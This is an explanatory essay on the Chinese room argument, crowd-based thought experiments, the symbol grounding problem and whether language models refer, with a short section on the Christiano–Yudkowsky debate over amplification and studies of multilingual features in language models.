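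The volunteers learned to follow the rules but didn't report any knowledge of what the letters stood for. Kaernbach then compared their response times with those of a control group who did know. If a volunteer unconsciously treated the letters as numbers, he might be fast and slow on the same problems as someone doing arithmetic. The two patterns were quite similar, but Kaernbach could explain the similarity by how much people had to hold in memory and by priming, where one item speeds up the response to the next. He found no sign of hidden knowledge of the numbers.

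Kaernbach's result is decent evidence that a person can memorise rules and use them well without learning what they are about, which was the open question about the clerk and his chess slips. It is weak evidence against virtual minds, because the addition table for a field of five numbers has only 25 entries, and nobody who believes in virtual minds thinks that such a table would create one. Even if Kaernbach had found hidden knowledge, it might have belonged to the volunteer rather than to a virtual mind.

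### A program that copies a brain

Other critics of Searle propose a program that would reproduce the firing of every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story, instead of storing information about restaurants. They ask how the program could fail to understand the story if the speaker understands it. Searle finds this an odd proposal from supporters of strong AI, since they had claimed they could explain the mind without studying the brain.

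He then gives the man a set of water pipes. The rulebook tells him which valves to open and close, and each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons. After he has turned the right valves, an answer in Chinese comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who thinks that the two together do, he replies that the man could learn the layout of the pipes and do all the "firings" in his imagination. In Searle's view, the pipes copy the pattern of activity in a brain but lack its power to cause understanding. He allows that materials other than neurons might have this power, but says it has to come from what the material does, not from the pattern alone.

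When Searle moves the pipes into the man's head, he again relies on the claim that no part of a person can understand what the person doesn't. Without that claim, he has only the judgement that a man and some pipes obviously don't understand. Paul and Patricia Churchland warned about judgements like this with their example of the man who waves a magnet in a dark room. They also wrote a "proof" with the same form as Searle's broader argument: electricity and magnetism are forces, brightness is essential to light, and forces are not sufficient for brightness, so electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light. The reasoning is valid, but the premise about forces is false, though it might have seemed obvious before physicists understood light. Von Buelow (2013) agrees with the Churchlands and adds that Searle's version relies on more than one meaning of "syntax" and "semantics".

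### Stadiums, gyms and nations

Nineteen years before Searle's Chinese room, the Soviet physicist and science-fiction writer Anatoly Mickevich, who wrote as A. Dneprov, described a similar setup with 1,400 operators in a stadium. In *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), Professor Zarubin seats young mathematicians in rectangles on the grass and gives them rules for passing binary numbers to one another. The narrator has to pass on the first four digits of each number he receives, and by the third hour he has done this about seventy times. When the student next to him gets bored and leaves, he passes his numbers to the man on her left instead.

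The next day Zarubin asks whether anybody knows Portuguese, and nobody does. He tells them they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian by acting as the parts of a computer called Ural. The Georgian delegation was its memory, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar and the Russians had the dictionary. The last word of the translation came out as nonsense, and the narrator thinks at once of the student who left. Nobody in the stadium had made a spelling mistake or could have corrected one, because none of them knew they were dealing with words.

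Zarubin takes this as proof that machines can't think. A student named Golovin objects that he and the other participants had been acting as neurons, and that nobody claims a single neuron has thoughts. Zarubin asks whether the air in the stadium was therefore full of "machine superthoughts" that none of them knew about. Golovin sits down, although Zarubin has mocked his objection without answering it. Zarubin's conclusion is still plausible for this particular translation, because he had prepared the program himself, so a person had already worked out how to get from Portuguese to Russian. He doesn't give this reason, and it wouldn't apply to a program whose rules nobody had worked out.

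In 1990 Searle used a gym full of English speakers to argue against neural networks, which are computer systems made of many simple units that switch one another on and off. Each person plays the part of a unit or a connection. Copeland suggests they could hand each other green tokens to encourage a neighbour to switch on and red ones to discourage it. Searle says that nobody in the gym understands Chinese, so the gym doesn't, and neither does the network it simulates. The step from the people to the gym is the same inference as the one about Bill the cleaner. Copeland points out that the step from the gym to the network conflicts with Searle's remark elsewhere that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't leave anybody wet. Real storms still make people wet, so even if the gym understands nothing, the network might.

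Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, describes the best-known crowd, which is larger still. He starts with a robot whose hollow head contains a team of little men and a card with a letter on it. Each man has one task, such as pressing output button 191 and changing the card to M if the card shows G and input light 17 comes on. Together they carry out a complete table of what a particular person would do in every state and in response to every input. Block then replaces the little men with the billion people of China, gives each of them a two-way radio, and has satellites display the letter. For an hour, they control an artificial body exactly as that person's brain would. In later retellings, the citizens often use telephones and each one plays a neuron.

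Block's nation would need far more people if each person stood for a line in a table than if each stood for a neuron. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that the Churchlands calculated Block would need at least 10^30,000,000 people, a crowd nobody can picture well enough to have reliable intuitions about it. The number is so large because a table needs a separate line for every combination of circumstances, and a hundred million on-off switches already have about that many possible settings. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a nation with one person per neuron would be too large for the Earth but easy enough to imagine.

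Block's main doubt about his nation is whether it would have experiences, though many people use the example to argue against understanding in machines. He asks whether there would be anything it is like to be the nation, for instance whether it would feel pain. He admits that intuitions about this are suspect, since a lump of grey tissue doesn't look like something that could feel pain either. But he answers that we know brains have experiences because we have them, while the nation groans and winces only because its designers made it copy us. Block was also one of the first to press the systems reply. The two views are consistent if something can understand Chinese without having experiences. Harnad denies that this is possible, and in his later work Searle also tied understanding to consciousness.

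### Dividing a question among many people

A practical version of this dispute arose in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a method called amplification. It starts with an agent that has good intentions and limited abilities, such as a person with one day to work. Many such agents work together on a question too hard for any one of them, and developers train an AI system to imitate the group. Copies of that system then form the next group, which can answer harder questions. Christiano hoped that each round would increase the system's abilities without changing its intentions.

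Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, objected in 2018 that the people in such a group, which he called a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", might have no idea what the group as a whole was doing. He accepts that Searle's room could understand Chinese even when the man in it does not, and his objection rests on this. A man who doesn't understand the conversation can't influence it, even to order a dish he likes from a Chinese restaurant. In the same way, good people who carry out the steps of a program they don't understand can't make the program good.

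Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that uses information about how sharply a curve bends. He asked how a series of workers could invent it if each had only one day, knew only arithmetic at the start, and was clever enough to learn algebra by the end. He could see how they might do it by blindly running a program that was itself intelligent, but then their good intentions wouldn't carry over to the program. He couldn't see how they would do it with understanding, because none of them would have time to learn the mathematics.

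Christiano agreed that a system isn't safe just because its parts are. His case depended on combining the workers in ways that don't introduce a search for harmful goals, and he thought people with little time would still eventually reach good enough answers. He thought the disagreement was about whether thinking can be divided into small pieces, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. Yudkowsky also doubted that developers could build a system that imitates people closely enough. This doubt, which progress in language models has since weakened, was separate from his worry about who understands what.

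One experiment was a game called relay programming, in which programmers take short turns at a hard problem and leave notes for whoever comes next. One sample problem is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes, counting itself. A useful first step is to sort the digits of each cube, since two cubes are rearrangements of each other exactly when their sorted digits match. Once someone has written this down, the next programmer can use it without having thought of it. One participant recalled a problem about prime numbers for which the team needed a quick way to check whether a number is prime. Someone could write that check in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

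The research organisation Ought ran a larger project on the same idea. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes dividing hard questions among people "who don't know the big picture", for which the organisation had built two pieces of software. By October 2019 it had more than 60 participants working over 150 hours a week in total. They now divided up the work of checking an expert's answer rather than the work of answering a question, and each judge could read only 650 characters.

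Experiments like these can show how much a team can do when no member sees the whole problem. They can less easily show whether a group can have a concept that none of its members has. In the relay, the programmer who wrote the check for primes knew what a prime is, and the others could rely on him. An expert's answer also comes from somebody who understands the subject. In both cases different people have different concepts, as in any company, and no concept belongs to the group alone.

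Yudkowsky's arithmetic workers would be a better test. If, after thousands of days, their notes explained how curves bend clearly enough for a new worker to follow in an afternoon, she would then have the concept herself. For the group to have it when no member did, the notes would have to be too long or too scattered for anyone to learn from, but good enough for the group to apply the concept to new curves, draw conclusions from it and explain its answers when asked. Supporters of the systems reply would say that such a group understands how curves bend. Searle would say that it produces correct explanations that nobody in it understands, and he would be right at least about the members.

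## How symbols come to be about things

A page of English about hamburgers gets its meaning from the people who write and read it, who know what hamburgers are. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could be about anything without borrowing their meaning from people in this way, and he called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is whatever connects symbols to the things they are about, beyond their links to other symbols. For example, Yudkowsky's imaginary workers could fill a library with marks that fit together perfectly, but that fit would not explain why the marks are about curves.

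### A Chinese dictionary for a reader with no Chinese

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad imagines someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each word he looks up leads only to more Chinese words, which Harnad calls a merry-go-round. Harnad thinks an adult might learn Chinese this way with great difficulty, as scholars have deciphered ancient languages, because an adult already speaks a language and knows a lot about the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and he says a machine with nothing but symbols is in much the same position.

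Harnad took his problem from the Chinese room, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes it from Searle's. Searle asks whether a machine understands, while Harnad asks how its symbols could have a meaning of their own, whether or not it understands them. A solution to Harnad's problem therefore wouldn't refute Searle, because a machine might contain symbols that really are about hamburgers and still understand nothing.

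Harnad's own solution starts with the senses. A person who looks at horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on the eye, which let her judge how alike two horses are. To recognise a horse as a horse, she must also pick out the features that horses share and that mules and donkeys lack. Harnad thought she mostly learns these features from experience, and that a neural network could learn them too. The word "horse" then names whatever has those features. Once she has a few such names, she can learn others from descriptions. If she knows "horse" and "stripes", she can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and could then recognise a zebra without having seen one before.

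### How many words a reader needs to start with

If this is right, a dictionary is useful to a reader who already knows some of its words. Suppose a dictionary has five entries: "light" means not dark, "dark" means not light, "day" is light time, "night" is dark time, and "time" consists of day and night. A reader who knows "light" and "time" can work out the other three. One word is not enough, because "light" and "dark" define each other, "day" and "time" define each other, and no word is in both pairs.

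*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) applied graph theory, the mathematics of points and the lines between them, to the same question about real dictionaries. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, did the calculations for four English dictionaries. They drew an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. A reader can learn all the remaining words from their definitions if he already knows at least one word in every circle of arrows, because he can then put the unknown words in an order where each definition uses only words he already knows. If he knows none of the words in a circle, he can't learn any of them this way, since each one's definition uses another word from the circle.

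The researchers first removed every word that no definition used, and repeated this until no such words remained. They called what was left the kernel. They then looked for the smallest set of words within it that would break every circle of definitions.

| Dictionary | Words counted | Words in the kernel | Smallest set found | Share of words counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 | 1.5% |
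| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 | 1.5% |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 | 1.3% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 | 1.5% |

The publishers of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries, which are for people with limited English, aimed to define everything using 2,000 words. A reader could in principle start with fewer than a quarter as many. For the two larger dictionaries, several days of computing produced sets of starting words that were close to the smallest possible, but smaller ones may exist.

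These figures are probably too low for a real reader, because the researchers counted only the first meaning of each word, ignored word order, and assumed that the reader already knew grammatical words such as "not" and "of". *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025), a follow-up study, lists the restriction to first meanings and the computing time among the limits of the earlier work.

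It is also unclear whether a reader could learn the starting words by looking at things. Of the 373 words for the Cambridge dictionary, 314 came from the densely connected centre of the kernel, where words are less concrete than those around it. The central words in the smallest sets were even less concrete than a random selection from the centre. This makes sense, because if a dictionary defines "cause" by "effect" and "effect" by "cause", the reader has to know one of the two already, and he can't point at either. The study shows how much a dictionary can teach someone who already knows the starting words, but it doesn't show that anyone could learn those words through the senses alone.

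### The room inside a robot

In the robot reply, some of Searle's critics accepted that a computer in a sealed room couldn't understand what a hamburger is, and suggested putting the computer in a robot. The robot would have a camera to see hamburgers and arms to pick them up, so its symbols would be connected to actual hamburgers.

Searle puts himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out make the arms move, but he doesn't know this. He follows the same kind of rules as before. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) explains that he regards the computer in the robot as another Chinese room. In his view, as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it, the cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese". Searle also remarks that anyone who wants to add a camera has conceded that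 handling symbols isn't enough.

That remark is fair, but his main answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply. Even though the man doesn't know where the symbols come from, the robot may still be connected with hamburgers. In a comment published with Searle's paper, the philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that a program alone was not enough, but thought that the right causal links between a robot and the world might be enough. He thought a link that runs through a man shuffling paper was the wrong kind, but admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

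Harnad agreed with neither side. He complained that people who expect meaning to come from connecting a computer to the world "in the right way" leave out the hard part. Picking out horses from everything else a camera might record is much of what a mind does, so he objected to treating the camera as an add-on to a mind that is already complete. But he also said that an internal image of a horse doesn't mean a horse any more than a photograph does. So anyone who builds a robot on his plan still has to explain why its images are about anything.

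### What "prime" and "zugzwang" could be connected to

Fodor and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam both thought that causes help to determine what a symbol is about. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagines an ant crawling over sand and leaving a line that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has had no contact with Churchill, even indirectly, so the line isn't a picture of him. Putnam also considers two computers without sensors that exchange messages that seem to be about apples. He argues that their words don't refer to apples, since the computers would carry on in the same way if every apple disappeared.

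A causal theory has to allow for mistakes. A man who sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse" is thinking about horses, although a cow caused the thought. Fodor proposed that cows can cause the thought only because horses do, while horses would still cause it if cows never did.

Causal theorists have more trouble with numbers, which don't cause anything. They might begin with small collections, such as six pebbles, which can form a rectangle with two equal rows, and seven, which can only form a single line. But nobody has handled a hundred-digit prime number of pebbles, and mathematicians reason about such primes without difficulty. Zugzwang is a little easier to account for, because positions on real boards cause players to notice it, though these positions needn't look alike.

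The chess clerk is a stranger case for causal theorists. If his rulebook is good, a zugzwang on the board outside leads, through the slips and sums, to a dotted circle on his page, and other positions don't. Causal theorists may therefore have to say that the dotted circle is about zugzwang. This would mean that a mark can be about something its writer has never thought of, not that the clerk has the concept.

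Other philosophers, including Ned Block and Robert Brandom, explain meaning by the part a word plays in reasoning. A person who understands "and" can infer "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet". This approach suits primes well. Someone who has the concept can infer from 91 being 7 times 13 that it is not prime, and can infer that any prime above 2 is odd. The approach also identifies what the clerk lacks, since he writes the dotted circle at the right moments but draws no conclusions from it, such as that Black would like to pass.

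Two different subjects can follow the same pattern. The rules for adding 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on match the rules for multiplying 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that 1 + 2 = 3 corresponds to 2 × 4 = 8. Someone who learned the rules with unfamiliar marks couldn't tell whether he was adding or multiplying. More rules narrow the possible meanings, but philosophers disagree about whether they can ever leave just one. Some sets of rules fail to give a symbol any meaning.

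For Searle, marks on paper have meaning because conscious people use them to mean things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that his 1980 argument doesn't directly support the link he later made between understanding and consciousness, since a person could accept the argument without the link, or the link without the argument.

Searle's view has one advantage with abstract concepts, because it allows a conscious mathematician to think about primes even if primes don't cause or look like anything. But it doesn't explain what makes her thought a thought about primes rather than odd numbers. She may picture rows of pebbles while a colleague pictures nothing, and they can still have the same concept. The difference between "prime" and "odd" seems to lie in the inferences the two mathematicians would draw, as Block and Brandom said. If so, abstract words should be the ones a machine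 has the best chance of learning from text alone.

### An octopus on a telegraph line

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model cannot learn what any word means because it has access only to the form of expressions. They defined meaning as a relation between that form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They illustrated the problem with a story that Coelho Mollo and Millière retell.

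Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything the two people talk about, but over a long time it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually be found out, because a castaway might ask how to build a coconut catapult, and an octopus that had never come across coconuts or ropes would have nothing useful to say.

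This prediction has not held up well for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023 that models often gave plausible replies to such questions. The octopus learned from two people's messages, while developers train models on hundreds of billions of words, including many about catapults. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore changed the story so that the castaways never notice the octopus. It is then in the position of Searle's operator, whose answers are assumed to be perfect, and the claim that its messages mean nothing depends on intuition.

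One reply to Bender and Koller is that how people use words carries a lot of information about what the words mean. Linguists have argued since the 1950s that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. A language model stores each word or piece of a word as a vector, a long list of numbers that gives its position in a space with many dimensions. During training the model adjusts these numbers to predict the next word, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up close together. "Bishop" would be near "knight", because both occur in chess books, and also near "cathedral". Coelho Mollo and Millière think it plausible that some of these positions reflect a word's role in inferences.

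The shape of a character in Harnad's dictionary is arbitrary, whereas a vector's position records how a word relates to other words. A sceptic can still say that the vectors are circular in the same way as the dictionary, because they relate words only to other words.

Another reply, which Rhee (2026) describes in two versions in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, is that the words a model learns from already refer to things. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's training text is made up of words with a history of use, not bare shapes. For example, people have used the name "Peano" to refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano since his lifetime, and most people who use it today never met him. Steffen Koch argues that a model can join such a chain of use, at least for names and some similar words, as a student does when she picks up a name from a textbook or defers to an expert.

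Putnam's ant helps show why this reply has some force. The ant's line has no history involving Churchill, whereas a model's "Churchill" comes from text by people who knew him or knew of him. But a photocopier also passes on the name with its history intact, and although the name on the copy refers to Churchill, nobody would say that the photocopier does. Mandelkern, Linzen and Koch give good reasons to think that the words in a model's output refer, but they need something more to show that the model uses the words to refer. The same distinction separated the clerk who writes "N–QB7" from a player who moves a knight.

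### Whether training can connect a model with the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière tried to supply what was missing by looking inside the model. They first distinguished five things that researchers call grounding. Referential grounding connects a word or an internal state with a thing in the world, such as "dog" with dogs. Sensorimotor grounding connects it with perceptions and movements, such as the sight of a dog. Relational grounding connects it with other words, such as "pet" and "furry". Epistemic grounding connects a word such as "dog" with stored facts about dogs. Communicative grounding happens when people in a conversation make sure they mean the same thing by "dog".

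They argue that only referential grounding would solve Harnad's problem. Harnad had relied on the senses, but an image of a dog inside a machine is another internal state that needs its own connection with dogs. This is a good objection to Harnad's plan as it stands. He could answer that dogs cause the image, which is true, but that alone doesn't make the image about dogs, since a scratch on the lens can also have a cause without being about it.

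Coelho Mollo and Millière published the final version of their argument in 2026 and explain it in a blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. It has to carry information about that thing, even through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training has to have kept it because carrying that information was useful. A standard example in philosophy is a frog's response to small moving specks. The response carries information about flies, and frogs have it because it helped their ancestors eat flies. The usefulness condition rules out the scratch on the lens and explains how a frog can be wrong when it snaps at a pellet.

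Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet both conditions. Text carries information about uranium and elections because people who dealt with them wrote it. Developers then fine-tune a model, training it further to give helpful and accurate answers. Whether an answer about uranium is accurate depends on uranium, so this training preserves internal states that carry the right information about it.

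They argue more tentatively that learning to predict text is sometimes enough without fine-tuning, and their example resembles the clerk's situation. Researchers trained models only on lists of moves in a board game, and some of these models developed internal states that match the positions of the pieces. When researchers changed those states, the models' next moves changed too. The training data didn't include a board, but these models seem to have kept track of one because it helped them predict legal moves.

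On this account, a body and a camera are neither necessary nor sufficient for symbols to be about things. A model can receive images and still have learned only patterns of pixels. A language model attached to a robot just to pass on commands gains no new connection with the world from the robot's movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière judge newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics differently. These systems learn from images, language and movements together, so training keeps some of their internal states because they lead to successful actions. This is a more careful version of the robot reply, which uses the history of the links to explain what Fodor had left unexplained.

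Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that theories of this type are plausible for frogs because frogs starve if they misidentify flies, whereas a language model only has to produce sentences that people approve of. The connection with uranium belongs to the human raters, and the model has it only through them. Cojocariu agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but thinks that only living things have it, because they encounter the world as something that matters to them.

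The objection works best where a rater approves of an answer because it sounds right. But developers also train models on problems that a program can check, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. The objection works less well there, because success doesn't depend on anyone's approval. A model that says 91 is prime will get a lower score however well it argues. People wrote the checking program, but they didn't decide that 91 is 7 times 13. For abstract subjects, then, borrowing from raters is only part of the explanation. Cojocariu could still say that nothing is at stake for the model when it gets the answer wrong, but that disagreement is about whether meaning requires a living creature.

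Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the 2026 post, raised a different problem. Engineers also tune the simple controllers that hold a machine at a steady speed or temperature, and they keep the settings that work. If that history gives a language model's states a meaning, it seems to give the controller's states one too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they say a system can have states about the world without having a mind or understanding anything. But it shows how little their conclusion establishes on its own, since even something as simple as a thermostat can have states about temperature. They also allow that a model's states may divide up the world differently from human concepts.

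### Sidestepping the problem

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two ways a person can arrive at claims about the world. She can interpret reliable texts, or she can ask a language model and interpret its output. P_human is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from the texts, and P_AI is the set she draws from the model's output. The output is sound when every claim in P_AI is also in P_human (P_AI ⊆ P_human). A claim in P_AI but not in P_human counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

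In Floridi and colleagues' diagram, people also have a direct route to the world through experience, and models have none. They conclude that a model has no meanings of its own and draws on content that people have already grounded. This is a sensible description of how people use chatbots, but it is less effective as an argument against Coelho Mollo and Millière, who agree that a model's links with the world run through human texts. They deny that a link has to be direct, and the diagram distinguishes direct from indirect links without showing that meaning depends on the difference. Most people also know about Napoleon only through texts and pictures.

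Rhee, a physicist, takes a position between the two. He points out that nobody can inspect the link between another person's word and its object. People judge that a speaker is referring to Paris in France because she can distinguish it from Paris in Texas, answer questions about it and accept corrections. Language models can do much of this. Rhee concludes that they may have a "derivative" kind of reference that comes from human practice and that training turns into stable numerical relations. He doesn't think they perceive or understand anything.

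Rhee's account fits the evidence best, partly because he claims so little. Floridi and colleagues could accept nearly all of it and keep their own description. They would still disagree with Rhee about whether reference that depends on other speakers should count as the model's own. People also depend on other speakers for what most of their words refer to.

### The same features in three languages

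If a model has learned something about what words mean, and not only which words follow which, the same internal states should appear when it processes the same thing in different languages. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced its calculation using a simplified copy of the model. The copy breaks the model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to a recognisable topic or task.

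Much of the calculation was the same in all three languages. The researchers found features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite that were active in every language, and separate features that represented the language and helped to choose the final word. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the word for "cold" in the language of the question. They also compared the features active in passages and in their translations, and found that the proportion shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

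Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used simpler tasks, such as translating a single French word into Chinese. They took three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, which had learned mostly from English text, and tracked the probabilities the model gave to possible words at each stage of its calculation. In the middle stages the English word was more probable than the Chinese one, and this reversed only near the end. So whatever the languages share inside this model leans towards English.

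These findings count against the idea that models handle each language as a separate phrasebook. They also suggest that the operator of a full-sized Chinese room might be working with the same numbers for the English "small" and its Chinese equivalent without recognising either. However, the researchers looked at what activated each feature before naming it, so the name "small" doesn't settle what a feature is about.

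The findings also don't show that the features refer to anything. Texts in different languages have similar patterns because the people who wrote them live in the same world, and models also learn from translations. A machine that had learned only how words relate to one another could therefore link the languages. The test with "small" and "large" is especially weak evidence that the features refer to things, because being opposites is a relation between two words, which Harnad's reader could find in his dictionary.

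## Using words and accepting proofs one does not understand

People regularly use words they only half understand, and they usually still talk about the right things. Putnam used himself as an example in his 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and everything he knew about elms, such as that they lose their leaves in autumn, was also true of beeches. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and if he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong.

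### Elms, beeches and arthritis

Putnam attacked a traditional view of meaning that rests on two assumptions. One is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain state of mind, which doesn't depend on anything outside the speaker. The other is that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to. If both are true, two people in exactly the same state of mind must use a word for the same things.

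He then imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where people speak English but call beeches "elms" and elms "beeches". One of them is a molecule-for-molecule copy of Putnam who has the same experiences and thinks in the same sentences. Yet Putnam means elms when he says "elm", while his copy means beeches. Since nothing inside the two men explains this difference, Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

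The difference comes from the people around them. Some people on Earth can recognise elms, and Putnam relied on them. He called this the division of linguistic labour and illustrated it with gold. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is gold. The wearer needs the word "gold" but doesn't need to know the test, because he can ask someone who does. Putnam thought philosophers had treated words as tools like hammers, which one person can use alone, when many are more like a steamship, which needs a crew.

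In 1979 the American philosopher Tyler Burge made a similar argument about thoughts in *Individualism and the mental*. His example is a man who has had arthritis for years and knows that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

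Burge then changes only the man's community. His body, his pains and the sounds he hears are the same as before, up to the moment he tells the doctor about his thigh. But doctors and dictionaries in this community use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh, so he is using the word correctly when he says he has arthritis there. Burge thinks that this version of the man has no beliefs about arthritis, since neither that word nor any other he knows means arthritis. The two versions of the man are alike inside but have different beliefs, so what a person believes depends partly on how other people use words.

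In 1975 Putnam assumed that he and his copy were in the same state of mind, and said that their words differed in meaning. Burge goes further and holds that their thoughts differ too. A review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews concludes from his argument that meanings are in the head after all, though the outside world helps determine which meanings they are. Putnam later agreed with Burge that things outside the head help determine a person's thoughts.

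According to Jackman's *Individualism and Interpretation*, the philosopher Donald Davidson criticised Burge for giving society this role. Davidson held that a speaker means whatever makes the best sense of what he says and does. On that approach, the patient could be using "arthritis" in a private, wider sense and be right about his thigh. But then he would have no reason to back down when the doctor corrects him. His backing down suggests that he meant to talk about the same disease as the doctor all along.

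Brian Loar raises a different objection, and Seymour (1992) sides with him in *Les expériences de Burge et les contenus de pensée*. They hold that Burge's case affects only how people report one another's beliefs in everyday life, not how cognitive psychology classifies thoughts. This objection is harder to answer, because a psychologist predicting when the patient would rub his thigh or telephone the doctor would make the same predictions in both communities. Burge's argument gives good reason to say that the patient's belief is about arthritis, but it doesn't follow that the community has improved his grasp of what arthritis is.

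### Believing that a sentence is true

In a version of the story that François Recanati (2000) tells in *Deferential Concepts*, the patient knows much less and has no idea what arthritis is. Her doctor says, "You have arthritis," and she goes home and tells her husband, "I have arthritis." The philosopher Keith Donnellan suggested that she believes only that she has some ailment the doctor calls "arthritis", not that she has arthritis. Moya and Grimaltos (2013), in *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*, likewise argue that a person can consider a proposition true without properly believing it.

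People use the same words to express a belief about a sentence and a belief about the world, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the sentence "The elm outside the town hall is dying" is true. If English speakers swapped "elm" and "beech" tomorrow, the sentence would become false, since they would call that tree a beech, but the tree would still be dying. A French gardener who knows no English can believe that the tree is dying without having any belief about the English sentence. Someone who has never heard of elms can believe that the sentence is true because the mayor said it, but couldn't pick out the tree.

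The two beliefs also lead to different conclusions. The doctor can infer from "she has arthritis" that one of the woman's joints is inflamed. The woman can infer only that she has whatever the word stands for, and that the doctor would say "yes" if her husband asked whether she had arthritis.

A student who reads the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan may be in the same position. Lacan taught that the unconscious is structured like a language. The student trusts her lecturer, who trusts Lacan, so she writes the slogan in an exam and would defend it against a friend who denied it. She can infer that Lacan was right about something to do with the unconscious. But she couldn't tell an examiner how dreams would differ if the unconscious were not structured like a language. The chess clerk had the same trouble when a grandmaster told him that "Black is in zugzwang" was true.

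Donnellan's account describes this student well, but it leaves out too much in other cases. Burge's original patient has many beliefs about his disease, most of them true, and one mistake about where it can occur doesn't make them all beliefs about a word. Even the woman who knows nothing about arthritis is worried about her health, not about a word.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber (1997) takes a position in between in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, distinguishing two ways of holding a belief. People use their intuitive beliefs freely as premises, without thinking about where they came from. For example, someone who sees leaves under a bare tree simply believes that the tree has lost its leaves. People hold a reflective belief inside another belief that gives a reason for accepting it, such as that a teacher said it or that somebody has proved it.

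Sperber's example is a schoolgirl, Lisa, whose science teacher says that there are millions of suns in the universe. Until now she has used "Sun" as the name of one object. She can guess that the teacher means things like the Sun, but not exactly what makes something a sun. So she believes intuitively that the teacher said there are millions of "suns", and that there are millions of whatever he means by the word. She can't remove the quotation marks and store the statement among her other beliefs about the world, because she doesn't yet have the concept it needs. Sperber still says she believes there are millions of suns, since she will assert it and draw some conclusions from it.

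He gives two reasons for thinking that people's minds keep such sentences in quotation marks. First, if people mixed half-understood statements with their other beliefs, contradictions could arise unnoticed. Second, people can talk about more concepts than they can think with. A boy at Sunday school can accept that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one, and understand each word separately, without any clear idea of what it would mean for them to be one.

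One could object that the boy doesn't really believe in the Trinity if he can't say what it is. Sperber replies that many of the religious beliefs anthropologists study wouldn't count as beliefs either, and that nothing would be gained by saying so. This is a fair reply about the word "belief", but Sperber's own account still implies a large difference between the boy and someone who understands the doctrine, if anyone does, and that difference is what matters for the question of understanding.

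### Thinking about something through other people

Recanati accepts that the woman in his story lacks what he calls the basic concept of arthritis, which would let her recognise ordinary cases, but he denies that her belief is about a word. He compares the doctor's "You have arthritis" with her own "I have arthritis", where "you" and "I" pick out the same woman in different ways. Similarly, the doctor thinks of arthritis as a medical condition he can recognise and she thinks of it as what the doctor calls "arthritis", but both are thinking about the disease. On this view, she uses the word to think about the disease, just as a person can think about a stranger as "the man who just telephoned" without the thought being about telephones.

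Recanati calls the woman's way of thinking about the disease a deferential concept, and in earlier work he described such concepts with a formula. If *s* is a symbol and *x* is someone who understands it, then R*x*(*s*) is a concept whose content is whatever *s* means to *x*. The woman's concept is R*doctor*("arthritis"), which works like mental quotation marks attributed to the doctor.

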